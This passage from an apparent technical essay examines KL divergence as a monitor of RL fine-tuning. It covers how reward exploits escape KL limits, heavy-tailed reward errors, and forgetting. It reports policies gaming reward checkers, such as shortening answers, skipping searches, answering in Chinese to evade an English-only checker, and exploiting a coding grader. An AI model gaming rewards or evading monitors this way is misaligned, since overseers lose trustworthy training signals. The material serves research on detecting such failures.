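With a KL budget of 10 nats, an exploit that began in one in a million responses could grow to appear in about 76 per cent of them. If the exploit works on only a few kinds of prompt, averaging KL over all prompts makes it even harder to detect.

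Making an exploit rarer in the reference policy gives little protection. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that under a fixed KL limit, a response with a small reference probability q can reach a share of roughly 1/log(1/q) of the trained policy's responses. A KL of 0.08 nats is enough to raise a one-in-a-million exploit to 1 per cent of responses, and the same KL could raise a one-in-a-trillion exploit to about 0.4 per cent.

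Russo compares this with chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. Under a chi-squared limit, the exploit's largest possible share shrinks with the square root of q. Raising the exploit from one in a million to 1 per cent produces a KL of only 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. But chi-squared would be a poor replacement for KL in a training log. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed and KL is 10 nats, chi-squared is about 485 million, and nearly all of it comes from responses too rare to appear in a batch.

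Many harmful changes don't require responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, and training lowers this to 50 per cent without changing how the refusals or the compliant answers read. The KL divergence for that request is then 0.51 nats, or about 0.001 nats per token if responses average 500 tokens. Gao and colleagues warn about small, targeted changes of this kind.

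A very low KL limits how much can go wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 20 percentage points at 0.08 nats and 10 at 0.02 nats. A near-zero sequence KL, measured correctly, therefore rules out a widespread change in behaviour on the sampled prompts, but not a fault in 1 per cent of responses, which would be unacceptable if the fault were leaking private data. At 2 nats and above, the bound is at least 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing.

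The log-ratios of individual responses can reveal an exploit that adds little to the average KL. In the one-in-a-million example, each exploit has a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, while every other response has one of about −0.01. A sample of 300 responses has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one exploit, which would be at the top of a list sorted by log-ratio. Sorting works less well when KL is high, because the log-ratios of ordinary responses then vary by several nats.

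### Heavy-tailed reward errors

An exploit that appears in 1 per cent of outputs can raise the average reward only slightly if rewards have a modest upper limit. When rewards have no limit, even a very rare exploit can dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping KL low may not prevent failure in that case.

They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean over the reference policy's responses, then for any target M and any KL limit ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

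The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is the gain you want. Leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The responses above t now contribute at least c to the average, since each scores at least t. The KL is at most

(c/t) × log(1 / reference probability of a score above t), plus a term that vanishes as t grows

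With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

The table applies this construction with c = 10 to two reward distributions. The probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
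| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by 10 points with almost no KL by giving an extreme response once in 100,000 times. Making the exploit rarer and more extreme doesn't reduce the KL needed for the same gain with the light tail.

The effect on the gold reward depends on why the extreme scores are so high. If the true quality of responses has a light tail and the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the responses with extreme scores are mostly ones the reward model has overrated. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case, as KL approaches zero, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the gold reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. A run could therefore log a very high reward at a tiny KL without having learned anything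 useful.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that draws 500,000 responses from the reference has only a 39 per cent chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit, and reinforcement learning can't reward a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Their result also doesn't apply to rewards with a fixed upper limit, such as the 0 or 1 from a program that checks answers, although ordinary low-KL exploits remain possible there.

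With light tails, a limit on KL also limits the gain in average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. For the light-tailed distribution in the table, a KL of 0.08 nats can't raise the average by even half a point. If the errors are also independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, so a high KL would be a good sign.

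The independence condition matters because errors that depend on true quality can limit or even reverse improvement, even when they are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and those errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores come mostly from these responses when their errors are large, so selecting ever higher scores can't push average quality beyond one standard deviation above the mean. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the formulas lead to 1.) If the errors instead affected only responses one to two standard deviations below average, strong selection would make the responses worse than the reference's.

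Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the Llama text were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

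Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of about 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that produced only the top 1.6 in a million of the Llama model's own responses would have the same KL.

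So KL protects well against exploits that look like gibberish, because the reference policy would almost never write them. Fluent exploits require much less KL. For example, the run with flipped signs that Ziegler and colleagues describe produced sexually explicit text, which was harmful but read like ordinary language.

The tests don't settle the question for every reward model. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Some future rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, may be naturally heavy-tailed. The light-tailed results also don't explain why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because reward errors depend on quality, as in the example above, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the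 open ones.

### Exploitation and stalled learning under a penalty

Recent experiments show that policies can exploit a reward with answers the reference model could plausibly write. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions using a search tool. Part of the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each claim in an answer against the evidence. The policy first cut its answers from 394 to 130 characters, which left fewer claims for the checker to contradict. A penalty for short answers partly restored their length, but then the policy stopped searching in 98 per cent of samples. After the researchers added a bonus for searching and a limit on tool use, the policy began answering in Chinese, which the English-only checking prompt handled badly.

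They argue that KL penalties and PPO-style clipping can't prevent this because both limit the size of a step and not its direction. That is fair for clipping, but a KL penalty does pull the policy in a particular direction, back towards the reference. However, it pulls equally on good and bad changes of the same size. Short answers may even lower sequence KL, since it accumulates over fewer tokens. The experiments don't test how much a stronger KL penalty would have helped, because they varied the weight of the checker's reward instead. They also used only one seed per setting.

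*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a stronger KL penalty on a model trained on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Without regularisation, the model exploited the grader in 49.8 per cent of cases under the system prompt used in training, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. The stronger penalty suppressed the exploitation, but the run still failed because the model learned almost nothing. Its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

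KL can be low both in that outcome and in an efficient improvement, so a low value doesn't show which has occurred. Russo describes a case in which success conditioning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful responses, barely moves the policy even without a penalty. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. The second action accounts for 50.5 per cent of the successes, so after one round the policy chooses it 50.5 per cent of the time. The success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain, and the KL is 0.00005 nats.

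For success conditioning, the distance moved does measure improvement. Russo proves that at each step the relative gain from the new choice of action equals the chi-squared divergence from the old policy. In the two-action case, the gain and the divergence are both 0.0001. But the gain is in whatever the success test measures. In the three-response example, with the proxy as the test, success conditioning gives the good answer and the exploit a probability of 0.5 each. The proxy reward rises from 0.2 to 1.0, a relative gain of 4, which equals the chi-squared divergence, but the gold reward is still 0.5.

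### Measuring the direction of change

Since distance can't separate Run A from Run B, some researchers have started to measure direction. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) look at the model's weights instead of its output probabilities. For each weight matrix, they subtract the starting values from the current ones and use singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the matrix has changed most. They then compare this direction at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction has stayed the same, and a value near 0 means it has turned.

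They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and compared it with a clean run. In the clean run, similarity averaged about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In the run that exploited the loophole, it was about 0.2 lower and fell below 0.1 in some layers. The exploiting run had a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but its proxy reward still reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Its true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

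Restricting the direction of updates worked much better in this experiment. Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean examples, then let reinforcement learning change the weights only along the main directions of that early training. With five directions, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. Two methods that smooth training, including gradient regularisation, only delayed the collapse.

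This is preliminary evidence from one small model and one kind of loophole. The two checkpoints fall on either side of the point where exploitation took over, so we would expect the policy to change direction between them. The comparison doesn't show that this change comes early enough to serve as a warning. A policy might also change direction for good reasons, such as when it has mastered easy problems and begins to learn a different skill. And if a run exploits its reward from the first few steps, its direction could stay steady throughout.

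The method also needs examples that the team knows are clean. With these, the team can measure direction more simply by sorting a sample of responses into types and tracking how common each type becomes. In the opening example, this would show a rise from 10 to 80 per cent in good answers for Run A and in exploits for Run B.

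## KL as a predictor of lost abilities

The case for KL as a sign of failure is strongest when training damages abilities outside the training task. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks as they learn a new one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. A team can't test every ability of a general-purpose language model, but if this finding holds generally, they could use KL to estimate the damage.

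### Two training methods, one curve

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy fixed answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarded the model's own answers with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

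With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers built a toy task that they could repeat hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even label was correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained (R²) for each measure of change.

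| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Runs from both training methods fell on the same forward-KL curve. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

### The oracle experiment

These results leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning protects old abilities for some other reason and merely happens to produce a low KL. The parity task can separate the two explanations because it has many equally accurate solutions. Suppose the original network sees an even digit and divides 80 per cent of its probability equally among the five even labels. Two trained networks could then reach the same accuracy at very different distances:

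| | Label "0" | Each other even label | Each odd label | Accuracy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps all even labels | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Nearly always "0" | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 3.69 | 1.77 |

One of the supervised runs used labels like those in the last row, with "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one. For the oracle run, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a network trained to copy the outputs of a reinforcement-learning run showed about the same small amount of forgetting as that run.

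This is good evidence that, in the toy task, forgetting depends on the final policy rather than the algorithm used to train it. Reinforcement learning usually stays close to the starting policy because it learns from answers the model already gives. The researchers prove that with a 0-or-1 reward, it converges to the policy closest to the starting one that always succeeds, under conditions that neural networks meet only approximately. They don't know why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities.

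### Why the logged KL is a different number

The forgetting law uses forward KL, which averages over the original model's responses, while RLHF runs normally log reverse KL. The two differ most when training eliminates something the model used to do. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer 20 per cent of the time, and training reduces that to one time in a million without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The forward KL is then 2.26 nats and the reverse KL is 0.22. If training makes the answer another thousand times rarer, the forward KL rises to 3.64 nats while the reverse KL stays at 0.22.

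Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL in the toy task, so an ordinary training log may still be informative. But the researchers report that comparison only for that task. A KL threshold set for one direction also can't be used for the other.

Forward KL is easy to log. Before training, the team saves a set of responses sampled from the reference policy. At each checkpoint, it computes the current policy's log-probability for each saved response and subtracts it from the reference policy's. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of forward KL, and the current policy doesn't have to generate any text.

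### What an R² of 0.71 says about one run

An R² of 0.71 leaves 29 per cent of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Suppose the loss of accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across all runs. The prediction errors then have a standard deviation of 5 × √0.29, or 2.7 points. If the curve predicts a loss of 5 points for a run, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 10. The curve is precise enough to compare groups of runs, but not to decide whether one run has kept its abilities.

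KL probably predicts forgetting less well among reinforcement-learning runs alone, because the R² of 0.71 comes from a fit that includes supervised runs, which moved further and forgot more. If the predicted losses of the reinforcement-learning runs have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the errors stay at 2.7, the R² among those runs is 0.12.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. Noise is a plausible explanation, but the zero average doesn't support it, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero.

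### A weaker relationship in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but KL predicted the amount of forgetting less well. The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27 per cent of the variation. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. Each cell below gives the forward KL, then the drop in percentage points.

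| Model and training task | Supervised, own correct answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
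| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the higher KL forgot less. The relation between KL and forgetting also varies widely by task. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after supervised training on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown. An alarm set at 10 nats would have flagged two of the six GRPO runs, both incorrectly.

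Forward KL also rises when a policy stops giving wrong answers. This may be one reason the Countdown values are so high, since a model that fails most puzzles at the start has many wrong answers to unlearn.

The first supervised method is the nearest practical equivalent of the oracle. It samples from the original model and keeps only the correct answers, which in principle gives the always-correct policy closest to that model. Training on a finite set of these answers still caused heavy forgetting, often with a large KL. This doesn't contradict the law, but choosing nearby targets is apparently not enough to keep a language model near its starting point.

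Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty. Forgetting was similar in both cases, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They conclude that the main protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own current answers.

### KL on the earlier task

As mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues object that KL on the current task can miss changes in behaviour on earlier ones. They therefore measure KL on prompts from the earlier task, and prove that

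change in average reward on the earlier task ≤ B × √(K/2)

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and K is the forward sequence KL on that task. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which the last section applied to reverse KL. The inequality holds in both directions, so reverse KL on the same prompts gives an equally valid bound. For this guarantee, the choice of prompts matters more than the direction of KL.

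For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound rules out a loss of more than 5 percentage points only if K is at most 0.005 nats per response, which is a very strict requirement. The bound also limits gains as much as losses, so a large KL on an earlier task could come from an improvement.

Luo and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on vision-language models that learned five tasks in succession, from medical questions to financial charts. The table compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task. It shows the average accuracy (%) on each task right after training on it and at the end of the sequence.

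| Model | KL penalty | Just after training | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. Final accuracy supports this, since it rose for the larger model and fell for the smaller one. But with the penalty, both models lost less of what they had learned. For the smaller model, this may be partly because it had learned less.

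The paper also says that *RL's Razor* attributes low forgetting partly to the KL penalty, but the runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty. Measured KL can predict forgetting even if penalising KL is a poor way to prevent forgetting.

Luo and colleagues got better results by limiting how much training could change the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. With this method, the larger model reached a final accuracy of 67.3 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the best of the other reinforcement-learning methods, and learned new tasks about equally well. KL on earlier tasks was also much lower than with that other method. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave only 56.2 per cent, so the choice of weights mattered.

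A team can measure KL on outside tasks with the saved-response method described above, using prompts for the abilities it wants to keep. The method doesn't need an answer key, so it also works for abilities that are hard to score, such as conversation. A high value shows which abilities to test, but the team still has to test them to find out whether the model got worse.

### Equal KL and unequal losses

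The damage at a given KL also depends on the starting model. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics or general instructions. They measured KL from the safety-trained model in the same direction as RLHF logs do, although they call it forward KL. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL rose, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. That would be 150 nats for a 500-token response, far above the usual limits for RLHF runs.

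Their method prepares a model for later fine-tuning by optimising the lowest average reward that any policy within a chosen KL distance could have. For a small KL of ρ nats, the largest possible fall in average reward is approximately

standard deviation of the reward × √(2ρ)

At 0.02 nats, this is 0.10 for a model whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that performs more consistently can therefore lose less at the same KL.

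Sabbaghi and colleagues trained one version of a mathematics model with ordinary GRPO and another with their own method. Both versions solved 73.0 per cent of the MATH500 problems. After identical fine-tuning on programming, their programming scores were almost equal, but the GRPO version solved 42.3 per cent of the MATH500 problems and the other solved 64.5 per cent. In the safety experiments, models trained with different settings of the method also had different safety scores at the same KL.

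A single KL value for the training task can't show which abilities are at risk, because some suffer much more than others within the same run. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model that can see extra information, such as a solution, teaches a copy of itself token by token. After the model trained on mathematics with a fixed teacher, its accuracy fell from 81.6 to 74.5 per cent on logic puzzles and from 62.9 to 58.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions, but rose from 48.9 to 52.1 per cent on tool use. The worst losses tended to be on tasks moderately similar to the training task.

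Learning from the model's own responses doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, since self-distillation does this too. When Wang and colleagues trained on four subjects in succession, one version of self-distillation with a continuously updated teacher collapsed after the third subject, while GRPO finished above the original model in every category. They prove that imitating such a teacher generally moves the policy further in KL than its success rate requires. They link this to forgetting by assuming that the law from *RL's Razor* holds.

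### Whether the law applies to learned reward models

The two direct tests of the forgetting law, by Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, rewarded verifiable success and used no learned reward model. Luo and colleagues also based their rewards on accuracy, with a penalty for very short outputs. The safety experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues are closer to ordinary RLHF, but they relate lost abilities to the KL produced by later fine-tuning on fixed answers, not by the initial safety training.

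The relationship between KL and lost abilities could be different with a learned reward model. If the original model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the closest policy that always succeeds has a reverse KL of log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. Once the policy always succeeds, a 0-or-1 reward doesn't push it any further. A learned reward model usually scores some acceptable responses higher than others, so the policy can keep moving. Part of the resulting KL may come from changes in length or style that leave other abilities intact, in which case a curve fitted to runs with verifiable rewards would overestimate the damage. InstructGPT's drop in performance on public datasets shows that training with a learned reward model can harm other abilities, so a team needs to fit the curve to its own RLHF runs before using KL to predict lost abilities.
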